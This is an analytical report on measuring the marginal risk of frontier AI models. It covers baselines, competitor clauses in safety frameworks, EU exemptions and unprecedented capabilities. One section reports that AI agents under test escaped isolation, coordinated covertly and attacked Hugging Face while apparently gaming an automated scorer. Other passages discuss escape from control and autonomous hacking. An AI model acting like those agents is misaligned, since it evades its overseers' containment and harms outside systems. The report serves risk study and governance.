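Uplift trials and risk models often report a ratio, such as 1.4 times the success rate or twice the expected loss. A ratio alone does not show how much harm a model adds, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* illustrates by comparing heart attacks and shark attacks. In cybercrime, a 10% increase in a $1 billion annual loss adds $100 million, while a tenfold increase in a $1 million loss adds only $9 million.

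Converting a relative increase in risk into an absolute one requires an estimate of the baseline, which is hardest to make for the rarest and worst events. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said that if a future repeat of Hong and colleagues' trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, they would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double. The increase in risk is much smaller than the increase in skill because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid being caught. The amount of risk that doubling would add depends on how likely such an outbreak already is.

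*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends first estimating the level of risk before AI, then setting a limit on how much risk a model may add, and only then estimating how much the model adds. This order makes it harder for a company to set the limit to fit its model. The approach works for risks that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but not for the loss of human control over AI, which has no pre-AI level to measure.

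Analysts can also add amounts together, provided that the scenarios don't overlap. This is especially important for a general-purpose model, because small increases in many kinds of misuse can add up to a large one. American regulators used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for the risks from a rocket launch's debris, toxic gas and blast, but later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. A company that assesses phishing, ransomware and biological weapons separately, as the earlier launch limits did with their three dangers, could find each increase acceptable without considering the total.

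## Using other AI models as the baseline

An estimate of what one company would change by withholding its next model needs a post-AI baseline, which includes the AI models already available, rather than the world before AI.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found that they don't consistently specify which baseline they use. An invented example shows why this matters. A developer's new model gives an amateur hacker a 5% chance of breaking into a company's network.

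| Baseline | Hacker's chance at the baseline | Marginal risk of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| The technology of 2023 | 2% | 3 points |
| The developer's previous model | 4% | 1 point |
| A competitor's model | 5% | 0 |

All three results are correct. A government that wants to know whether AI has made hacking too easy needs the 3-point figure, while a developer deciding whether to release this model may care more about the zero.

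The 2023 baseline stays fixed, so comparisons with it show the total increase. The other two rise as developers release new models. If every model adds one percentage point and each developer compares its model with the latest one, each will report a one-point increase, even after the hacker's chance of success has reached 20%.

A developer can use both kinds of baseline. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. The company judges this against what a well-funded team could do without the model, for example with only the best AI models of 2023. A competitor's release therefore doesn't affect whether Anthropic's model crosses the threshold, but it can affect whether Anthropic decides to go ahead.

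Anthropic also compares new models with its own earlier ones. It promises an extra risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any model whose risks it has already publicly analyzed. This is safer than comparing each model with the last one released, because small improvements add up until they trigger a new analysis. However, Anthropic decides what counts as "significantly" more capable.

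### Competitor clauses in 2025

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

| Company | Date of policy | How other companies' models could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
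| OpenAI | April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It might adjust its security if its model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | It would treat a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model |
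| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considered what a model added to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It considered what a model added to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Most of these clauses were new. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. OpenAI's first framework, from the same year, had no such clause. Google DeepMind moved slightly the other way in September 2025, when it removed a line saying that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

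When OpenAI added its clause, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's text allowed the company to lower its safeguards only if it rigorously confirmed what the rival had done, judged that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announced the change. It also had to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to prove it. Staying more protective than the rival would stop OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but it does not set a minimum level of protection. If the rival weakened its safeguards again, OpenAI could weaken its own too, provided that they remained slightly more protective and the company still judged the added risk to be small.

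Under Meta's test, if two models could each help someone carry out the same attack, neither would count as critical, because the attack would not depend on either one. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, has a definition that could cover both models. It includes the risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident, and a model can contribute to an attack even if the attacker could have used another one.

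### What changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy also committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time.

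The new policy separates what Anthropic will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise that Anthropic will meet the industry standard alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In July, Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen. It describes its old policy as a commitment to keep absolute risk acceptable regardless of what other developers did, although the 2025 version already contained the competitor clause in the table.

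Competitors' behavior used to be grounds for an exception to Anthropic's policy, and now it shapes the whole policy. But Anthropic has also made it harder to rely on the comparison without disclosing it. Every three to six months it must publish a report on the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and it must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if the model adds little to the combined risk from all companies' models. If Anthropic finds that the industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify continuing, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report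 along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

These rules address concealment better than risk. They require Anthropic to tell people that the total risk is high, but they don't set a level of risk at which it must stop.

Anthropic also made three commitments that depend on its competitors. They mainly concern "highly capable" models, which roughly means ones that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

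- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

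The third commitment lets a competitor's good practice raise the standard, which doesn't happen in device law. The other two may rarely apply. The first requires clear evidence that Anthropic is far ahead, which it is unlikely to have when several companies are close together, and the second doesn't apply if even one competitor is careless.

OpenAI changed its text more slowly. In May, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its *Preparedness Framework*, which contains the competitor clause, remained the foundation of its approach. In August the company announced that it was rewriting the document, according to Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI thought its upcoming Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for hacking. On September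 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met that threshold, a decision it made using the existing framework.

OpenAI has since put more emphasis on evidence about the model itself. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published later in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company has also called for shared limits on AI development, arguing that a company that holds back alone can lose ground. Anthropic's reasoning is similar, but OpenAI concludes that every company should have to meet the same standard.

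### When matching a competitor adds little risk

The companies' argument is strongest for deliberate misuse. If an equally capable model without safeguards is already available, an attacker can use it instead, so safeguards on a second model may protect almost nobody. Safeguards can also add substantially to the computing a model needs. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models adds about 20%.

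Williams and colleagues write that, assuming the two models are equally capable, this argument holds only if attackers know about the unprotected model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using both models together.

Attackers may not know which model would help them most, and may simply use the most famous one. Switching can also be hard, since running an open-weight model takes computing power and technical skill that someone used to a chatbot may not have. Suppose 1,000 people want help with an attack, and 800 of them know about the unprotected model and can use it. If the developer of a more popular model removes its safeguards, the other 200 can get help too. The number of people who can get help rises by 25%, even though removing the safeguards was supposed to make no difference.

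Williams and colleagues think the condition about combining models is the least likely to hold. Models have different strengths, so an attacker might use one to plan an attack and another to write the code. Even models with the same overall test score may fail on different questions.

A company also has to establish that the competitor's model is as dangerous and as poorly protected as it seems. Developers have difficulty assessing even their own models. OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Competitors' models are harder to assess because public test results may use different methods or exaggerate a model's abilities, and companies keep some safeguards secret. Williams and colleagues found that none of the frameworks explained how the company would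 make these assessments.

A mistake becomes more likely as the number of competitors grows. Suppose a company examines five well-protected competitors and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that any given one has weak safeguards. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A single false alarm is enough to justify lowering the company's own safeguards, and the company has a commercial reason to believe it.

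### Accidents and accumulation across developers

The argument is much weaker for accidents. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice harms its own users whether or not another company's chatbot gives equally dangerous advice. If a second company lowers its safeguards, more people are exposed to such advice.

Loss of control is another risk that grows with the number of models. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control and a second model has the same chance independently, the chance that at least one escapes is:

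**1 − (0.99 × 0.99) = 1.99%**

The second model adds 0.99 percentage points, almost as much as the first. With ten such models, the total risk reaches 9.6%, and the tenth still adds about 0.9 points. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds less than one percentage point to the risk from the other nine.

Independence is a strong assumption. The companies use similar methods, so if one model is controllable, the others are more likely to be. At the extreme, if the models all fail together or not at all, ten models carry the same 1% risk as one. But the total could also be higher than 9.6%. Williams and colleagues suggest that escaped models might amplify each other's harmful behavior or exchange code.

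When each model's risk is large, adding up the marginal risks can leave out most of the total. Suppose each of three companies has an independent 50% chance of causing the same catastrophe. The total risk is 87.5%. If any one company stopped, the risk would fall to 75%, so each company's marginal risk is 12.5 percentage points. The three marginal risks add up to only 37.5 points, which leaves 50 points that no company's calculation includes.

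Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have become ill without the exposure at that mine. By that reasoning every mine's marginal risk is zero, even though the mines together caused the cancer. Some jurisdictions would hold every operator liable anyway. An AI company could face a similar claim if its model was one of several that contributed to an injury. Its position might be worse if it had dropped a safeguard against the danger because a competitor lacked one.

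### The objection to marginal risk as a standard

Some critics object to using marginal risk as a standard for AI companies, even if the companies measure it well. A laboratory that might leak a deadly virus is not excused because another laboratory is equally careless, and an airline could not persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had more crashes. Williams and colleagues mention a partial exception, which is that biosecurity experts may consider the added risk from another laboratory relatively low if several already work with the same virus. But those laboratories work under strict regulation that frontier AI companies do not face.

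The critics also point out that there are only a few frontier developers. If the total risk of human extinction from AI were 10% and ten companies contributed equally, each company's share would be roughly 1%, which would still be unacceptable.

Another problem is that a company can reduce the marginal risk of each release without slowing down, by releasing smaller upgrades more often. Ten upgrades that each add 0.1 points add as much risk as one that adds a full point. A limit on each release therefore does little without a limit on the yearly increase. Even a yearly limit for each company would not control the total, because ten companies could each use their full allowance.

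The critics' deeper worry is that the standard discourages cooperation. If every company treats the others' behavior as fixed, none has a reason to propose that they all stop, and the standard can make a bad situation look reasonable.

One reply is that companies justify their work mainly by the belief that their involvement improves the chances of a good outcome, rather than by saying that they add little risk. For example, they do safety research that a less careful company would not. Anthropic makes this argument in its policy. The argument could be right, but it is about benefits, so evidence of a small marginal risk doesn't support it. Every company can also make the same argument about itself, even though they can't all be more careful than the others.

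Another reply is that simple addition exaggerates each company's share, because several models might cause the same catastrophe or fail for the same reason. This is correct but not very reassuring, because in the example with three companies, the overlap reduces each company's marginal risk to 12.5 percentage points while the total stays at 87.5%.

A better reply is that a company usually has to decide without controlling its competitors. If they will continue whatever it does, it should consider the difference its own decision makes. This reasoning does not work for a government, which can set rules for every company at once, and it is weaker whenever a company's choice affects what the others do. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as a comparison with the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Much of the argument depends on those risks being unavoidable, but a competitor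 might relax its own safeguards in response to Anthropic's choice, and the policy itself commits Anthropic to promoting regulation that would reduce those risks.

Commitments that depend on what competitors do partly address the worry about cooperation. If each company would rather be careful but fears being the only one, a promise to match the others' safeguards gives all of them a reason to start. This works only if the companies can check each other's safeguards.

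### How this differs from predicate creep

Using post-AI baselines resembles predicate creep in medical devices. The baseline includes products that companies accepted by comparison with earlier ones, so small increases in risk can accumulate unnoticed. In both cases, a company can also gain by choosing a poor comparator. Williams and colleagues warn that the least responsible AI developer could set the standard for the industry, just as a manufacturer may choose a mediocre predicate even when a better device is on the market.

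A new artificial hip mostly replaces another option, because a patient usually receives only one per joint, so predicate creep changes the risk per patient. AI models remain available side by side, and attackers can combine them. The total risk can therefore rise even when each new model is exactly as dangerous as the last. The bound on drift for medical devices does not capture this increase.

Comparing a new product with those already on the market is also more defensible for AI than for medical devices, but only when the risk is misuse. An attacker looks for the most useful model, so if a dangerous one is freely available, withholding another may change little. A second bad hip implant still does harm when one is already on the market, because the patient who gets it might otherwise have received a good one. Accidents with chatbots are much the same, because the user might otherwise have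 used a safer one.

FDA reviewers judge the comparison for medical devices, while AI companies judge it themselves under the voluntary frameworks, often without access to the other company's model. The FDA can also take a bad predicate off the market, but nobody can recall copies of a competitor's AI model if its weights are public.

AI baselines can also change faster than device baselines. Device manufacturers often cite predicates that have been on sale for several years, which gives doctors at least some time to discover problems. AI developers may compare a new model with one that is only a few months old. And they can use the comparison to weaken the protections on a model already in use, so the standard can drop across the industry in a few weeks if one company's decision leads others to do the same.

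### "Similarly safe" models in the European Union

The European Union has a provision that resembles the predicate more closely. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way for developers of the most capable models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It lets a developer claim some exemptions if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

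According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer can be exempted from testing by independent outside evaluators by showing that its model is similarly safe to one already shown to comply with the code. That judgment depends partly on whether the two models perform comparably on benchmarks. *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes another exemption, from publishing summaries of the safety framework and the model report.

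Resemblance therefore matters less here than in 510(k) clearance. Before a developer puts a model on the European market, the code generally requires it to identify the model's large-scale risks, analyze them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the developer must add protections and assess the model again. The developer is judging absolute risk, so a reference model that has been through this process is a much better starting point than a medical device that nobody ever assessed.

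Whether the provision prevents drift depends on which models can serve as references. If every reference must have had a full outside evaluation, drift stays within a single margin because each exempt model is compared directly with a fully evaluated one. But a model exempted from outside evaluation can still comply with the code. If it can then serve as the reference for the next model, a chain can form. For example, if "comparable" allows a two-point increase on a test of hacking ability, the score could rise ten points over five models without any outside evaluation.

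Benchmarks also show only part of how similar two models are. Samwald and colleagues themselves want developers to consider the software around a model and the computing power available when people use it. Two models with equal scores may pose very different risks if one can act on its own for days and the other only answers questions.

Other parts of the code limit the drift. Developers must define tiers of risk in advance, so a series of small increases should eventually move a model into a higher tier, where stronger protections apply. This works only if the developer measures each model against the tiers and does not move their boundaries. The developer chooses the tiers itself, but must justify them and record any changes to its framework. It must also monitor its models after release and reassess the framework at least once a year, or sooner if a serious incident or near miss involving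 its own or a similar model suggests that one of its models poses unacceptable risks. Device law is weaker on this point, because even a Class I recall rarely disqualifies a predicate.

The code is less clear about comparisons with competitors' models. Williams and colleagues read it as apparently allowing a developer to compare its model with open models when deciding how well to protect it from theft. That makes some sense, since a thief gains little by stealing a model if an equally capable one is free to download. They could not tell whether the code also allows such comparisons for safety measures, such as those that stop a model from helping with an attack. If it does, a developer could follow the code while letting its least careful competitor influence how much protection its users get.

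## Capabilities that have no predecessor

A company can compare its model with a competitor's, but AI developers and governments increasingly face systems that do things no earlier program or person did, or did in the same way. People say such a capability has "no predecessor." The phrase can mean three things, and each affects the calculation of marginal risk differently.

### Three meanings of "no predecessor"

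People sometimes say a capability has no predecessor when it only makes an old harm cheaper to inflict. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that AI is making sophisticated hacking cheaper and more accessible, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Criminals were breaking into hospitals' computers long before that, so there is a baseline for comparison.

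"Unprecedented" can also mean that an old harm has reached a new speed or scale. In November, Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents. He was concerned that attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws "at a scale that was once unimaginable", although he did not think AI had invented new kinds of attack (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

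In the strictest sense, a capability has no predecessor if it can cause harm in a way that was not possible before AI. One example is an AI system escaping human control.

The expected harm from an attack is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm from each success (N × p × H). The table shows what changes under each meaning.

| Meaning | What changes | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
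| An old harm becomes cheaper | Mainly N, because more people can afford to try | Known, at least roughly |
| An old harm reaches a new speed or scale | N, p and H, possibly beyond the range of past data | Known, but a poor guide |
| A harm arrives by a new route | p for that route, which used to be zero | Zero or undefined |

Comparison works reasonably well when AI makes an old harm cheaper to cause. Suppose criminals try a certain attack 100 times a year, succeed 2% of the time and cost each victim $1 million. The expected loss is $2 million a year. If a cheap AI tool raises the number of attempts to 1,000 and changes nothing else, the expected loss is $20 million and the marginal risk is $18 million. But this estimate requires measuring the number of attempts, which an uplift trial can't do.

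A large change in speed is harder to handle, because its effect may not be predictable from old data. Suppose a company takes 10 days to install the patch for a newly announced software flaw, and attackers need 30 days to turn the flaw into a working attack. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 15 days, the company still installs the patch in time. If AI cuts it to 5 days, the company is exposed for 5 days with each new flaw. Harm can also rise sharply when attacks happen at once. When attackers shut down one hospital, ambulances can go to others, but shutting down every hospital in a city on the same night does much more harm than the same attacks would do separately.

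*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* borrows a similar division from earlier research on cyberattacks, in which AI can improve an attacker's capabilities, increase the number of attacks or create novel risks. Its example of a novel risk is an attacker who overcomes previously sufficient defenses by attacking more often and more widely. The line between the second and third meanings is therefore not sharp, because a big enough increase in scale can make new attacks possible.

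OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could introduce "unprecedented new pathways". OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity because, it explained, with the right tools and access Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Skilled human teams can already find such flaws and develop ways to exploit them, so whether Astra opens a new pathway depends on whether doing this without step-by-step human guidance counts as one.

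### Zero and undefined baselines

If the baseline is zero, the formula for marginal risk becomes:

**marginal risk = absolute risk − 0 = absolute risk**

Comparing a new system with its predecessor doesn't help when the baseline risk is zero. People make the comparison largely because absolute risk is hard to estimate, but with a zero baseline the marginal risk equals the absolute risk, so they have to estimate it anyway. They also can't express the increase as a ratio, because that would mean dividing by zero. A baseline close to zero causes almost the same trouble. If a risk rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, it has grown a hundredfold, but the marginal risk is still 99% of the absolute risk.

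A zero baseline also rules out the argument that a new system is acceptable because it is no riskier than its predecessor, since any risk is greater than zero. Taken literally, the method would reject a useful new capability that had a one-in-a-billion chance of hurting someone. Most people wouldn't want that, so they have to decide, without a predecessor for comparison, how much absolute risk to accept.

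When AI creates a new route to an old harm, the baseline risk of the harm can be much higher than that of the route. Suppose a city has a 20% chance per decade of a blackout caused by hackers, and AI gives hackers a new way to cause one. If the same hackers switch to the new method and succeed as often as before, the chance stays at 20%. If the new method adds an independent 5% chance, the total is 1 − (0.80 × 0.95), or 24%, a marginal risk of 4 percentage points. An analyst who looked only at the new route could report an increase of up to 20 points in the first case, where the true increase is zero, and would report 5 points in the second, where it is 4.

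An undefined baseline is a different problem from a baseline of zero. Nobody died in an airplane crash before airplanes existed, so the baseline for that harm was zero. But nobody can say whether flying was more dangerous than what it replaced without first deciding whether it replaced the ocean liner, the train or staying at home.

The baseline for loss of control over AI can be either zero or unknown. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, published by the research group SaferAI in December 2025, notes that marginal risk applies "somewhat differently" to loss-of-control scenarios because they have no baseline. More historical data would not help, since these scenarios could not occur before AI existed. One analyst could enter zero and treat the whole risk as marginal. Another could argue that the right predecessor is an army that stops obeying its government, or last year's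 AI models, but nobody has a reliable number for either. Until analysts agree on a predecessor and measure its risk, they have no baseline to subtract.

An undefined baseline is more likely to mislead than a zero baseline, because an analyst can get very different answers by choosing different predecessors, and each answer will look equally precise. When the baseline is zero, the analyst at least knows to estimate the absolute risk.

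### Testing a candidate predecessor

Even a very new capability usually resembles something. A resemblance is useful for estimating risk only if it extends to whatever determines how often the harm occurs and how bad it is. Three questions help to check this:

- **Limiting factor:** Is the new system held back by the same thing as the old one, such as a shortage of skilled people?
- **Frequency:** Does anybody know how often the predecessor causes the harm?
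- **Defenses:** Do the protections that work against the predecessor also work against the new system?

The table applies these questions to three hard cases from 2026.

| Case | Best candidate | Same limiting factor? | Known frequency? | Same defenses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | A criminal hacking group | No | Only roughly | Partly |
| Takeover of a simulated company network | Professional security testers | No | Not on this network | Probably, but the test left out important ones |
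| Weaknesses in cryptography | Expert codebreakers | Probably not | No | Yes, but they take time |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of tens of thousands of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

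The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gave an early account that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR later concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. A mistake in the test had given many of them impossible tasks, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR's figures are approximate because its investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

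The best candidate for a predecessor to the agents is a criminal hacking group, which also divides a large job among many participants. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent an estimated 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods. A computer worm is a poorer match. It also spreads without a person directing each step, but it follows fixed instructions and can't plan a project or delegate work.

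Criminal groups have to find skilled people, pay them and trust them. The agents formed a group without these difficulties, with more than 50 joining the board within a few hours of the first message and about 700 taking part in the attack less than three days later. METR also found that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, often because some of them risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Their numbers depended on how many agents OpenAI was running and how well it kept them apart, so the size of criminal groups cannot be used to predict how large such an attack could become.

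Police and industry have rough figures for attacks by criminals. For AI agents, The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Like a count of device recalls, this count can't be converted to a rate without a total, in this case the number of agent runs.

The defenses against criminals and AI agents overlap more. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. A company that protects its credentials is therefore safer from both criminals and AI agents. But the threat of prison, which deters some criminals, has no obvious effect on an agent. OpenAI could also have prevented the attack by containing its own agents, whereas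 no comparable company can contain a criminal group.

The case also exposes a gap in the usual formula. Murray and colleagues calculate expected losses from cybercrime by starting with the number of attackers. No person decided to attack Hugging Face, so if analysts count only people, both the number of attackers and the expected loss are zero. They can fix this by counting agents as attackers, but then they need to know how often an agent attacks something without instructions to do so. Crime statistics do not cover attacks with this cause, even though the harm was an ordinary break-in.

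### The simulated company network

On December 1, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had compromised Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, in every run they completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network has stronger security than the small, weakly defended one that a model first beat in April, and AISI did not deliberately plant a way in.

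These models have a much closer predecessor than the agents in July did. Companies already pay professional security testers to break into their networks and report how they did it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the models forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, as good human testers do. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier networks.

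The number of experts and the price of their time limit human testing. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so $1 million would buy about 6,000 runs. The gap between AI and human experts can be even larger in speed than in cost. Digital Today reported that in an earlier AISI evaluation, GPT-5.5 took just over 10 minutes to solve a task that AISI thought could take a human expert about 12 hours. That was a single task. An ordinary attacker also can't buy runs like AISI's, because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. But if a similar model without safeguards became available, the supply of experts would no longer limit the number of attacks.

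Human testers' success rates on other networks don't show how they would have done on Zero Energy. A fair comparison would give a team of testers the same network, time and starting point. The starting point matters because a configuration error let the models reach internal systems more easily than AISI had intended. AISI's result shows what the models can do, but AISI did not measure how much they would help a human attacker.

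The comparison of defenses is also incomplete because Zero Energy had automated protection but nobody watching for intruders or responding to them. Some of Windows' own protections were off, and the network had no cloud services or real users. A security team might have stopped the models or a human intruder. The result still matters because the hardened network alone did not stop the models. In its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC said that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

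The test mainly shows an old harm becoming easier to cause, possibly on a much larger scale. Comparison can still work here, but someone has to make it. An old harm fits awkwardly under OpenAI's Critical rating, which is for unprecedented pathways. One reason is that a single break-in by an AI model can closely resemble one by a person, while thousands at once would not.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

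On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* that neither the companies nor the US government has revealed which standards are affected. They also have not said publicly whether the findings break those standards or only weaken the mathematical assumptions behind them.

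Expert codebreakers are the obvious predecessor. Cryptography already depends on them, because people come to trust a code after human experts have repeatedly tried and failed to break it. But if an AI model can explore ideas that people overlook, or explore far more ideas than people can, that record is weaker evidence that the code will survive attacks by AI. The companies have not published their methods, so outsiders can't tell how much the models did on their own. The change in the limiting factor is therefore only probable.

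Little is known about how often either people or AI systems find weaknesses in cryptography. Government codebreakers have good reason to keep their successes secret, so the public record undercounts what people have achieved, and AI's record is short. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum method for digital signatures, and a new way to attack a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither finding affected systems in use, but the discoveries announced in December concerned cryptography that is in use. A few findings can show that the capability exists, but they are too few to estimate a rate.

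Defenses are the part of the comparison that applies best to AI. When somebody breaks a code, the remedy is to replace it with one based on different mathematics, whether the codebreaker was a person or a model. Replacements are already available because governments and companies were preparing for quantum computers. In July, the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argued that there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", provided that AI does not undermine every hard problem that codes rely on.

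The difficulty is time. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to finish switching their own systems several years from now, but now aim for the first half of 2027. Switching also can't protect messages that someone has already copied and stored.

The joint statement emphasizes that the weaknesses "have always existed". This is true of the mathematics, but attackers can't use a flaw that nobody knows about. The risk depends on who can find the flaw, and AI may have changed that.

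Outsiders can't yet tell which meaning of "no predecessor" applies. If the findings reduce the time needed to break a code from a trillion years to a billion, the marginal risk is practically zero for now. If they make breaking it feasible, the harm could exceed any on record, because a single standard can protect millions of systems. The companies' assurance that there is no immediate threat is some evidence against the worst case, but only they and governments have seen the findings.

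### The case that everything has a predecessor

A skeptic could reply that none of these cases was really new. Criminals have long worked in groups, computer worms have spread without human guidance, and experts have broken codes for centuries. An analyst who calls a capability unprecedented ignores that experience and may have only imagination to rely on, when even a rough predecessor can rule out some wild guesses.

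The NCSC has given this view some support. In November it said that attackers were not exploiting any new weaknesses with AI agents, and that the agents' tools offered no capability a typical attacker would lack, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The chapter *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) in its annual review adds that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what attackers want.

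But the risk can change even when the methods are familiar. The same NCSC statement reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, helped by cheap open models. According to the annual review, AI is also highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient and let them operate on a larger scale.

A rise in AI-assisted attacks doesn't prove added risk either. The marginal risk depends on the total number of attacks and the damage they do. In early November, experts had not yet seen exploitation grow in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. AI-assisted attacks could still have risen sharply without changing the total much, if many of the people now using AI would have attacked anyway.

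### The reference class problem

The skeptic is right that everything has a predecessor, but everything has more than one, and the difficulty of choosing among them is called the reference class problem. For example, a 50-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs to the classes of 50-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners. Each class has a different death rate, and statistics alone are not enough to decide which one to use for this person.

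It affects AI in the same way. Suppose a new AI agent breaks into an outside system in 1 of every 1,000 security tests (an invented figure).

| Predecessor | Break-ins per test | Verdict on the new agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional testing software | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 times riskier |
| Human security testers | 1 in 10,000 | 10 times riskier |
| Last year's AI agents | 1 in 100 | 10 times safer |

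The choice of predecessor can reverse the conclusion. The same agent has a positive marginal risk when compared with the first two predecessors and a negative one when compared with the third.

The more closely a predecessor matches the new case, the fewer examples there are. July's break-in is the only publicly known attack by hundreds of cooperating AI agents during a test, and one case can't give a reliable rate. There are a huge number of cases of unauthorized access to a computer, but most of them have little in common with what happened at Hugging Face. An analyst has to trade similarity against the amount of data, and reasonable people will do so differently.

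The person who chooses a predecessor often has an interest in the result. A company that wants to release the agent in the example would prefer to compare it with last year's agents, while a critic would prefer the testing software. Cytori had a similar incentive when it described its devices broadly enough to match older ones. The incentive does not always favor a risky predecessor, because a company may benefit from telling investors that its model is unprecedented and regulators that it is ordinary. Knowing who chose the predecessor is therefore not enough to correct for the bias.

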